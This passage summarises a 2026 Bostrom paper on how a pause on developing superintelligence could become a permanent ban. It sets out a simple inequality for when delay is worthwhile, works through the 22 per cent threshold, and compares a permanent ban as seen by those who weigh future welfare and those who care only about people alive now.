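In the 2026 paper, Bostrom adds two more ways that a pause could turn into a "de facto permaban". First, people often avoid an immediate risk even when they would accept the same risk later, so they might postpone the launch each time it came due. Second, even leaders whose preferences stayed consistent over time might always want to wait a few more decades, because they are rarely very old or very ill, and their successors might feel the same. Competition would probably prevent indefinite delay, but it might happen if a single dominant country or an international body controlled the launch date.

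Let *k* be the chance that a delay never ends. Waiting is then better only if

*P′*(1 − *k*)(1 − *f*) > *P*

If a careful approach raises the chance of success from 70 to 90 per cent, a century's delay is worthwhile only if *k* is below about 22 per cent. The share of galaxies lost does not noticeably change that figure. This supports Bostrom's preference for pauses that are sure to end.

A permanent ban on superintelligence would be a disaster both for people who value total future welfare and for those who care only about people alive now and hope that AI will cure ageing. The two groups would disagree about a permanent ban on leaving the solar system once an aligned superintelligence existed, because people alive now could still have very long and comfortable lives, but humanity would give up nearly all the welfare that the rest of the reachable universe could support.
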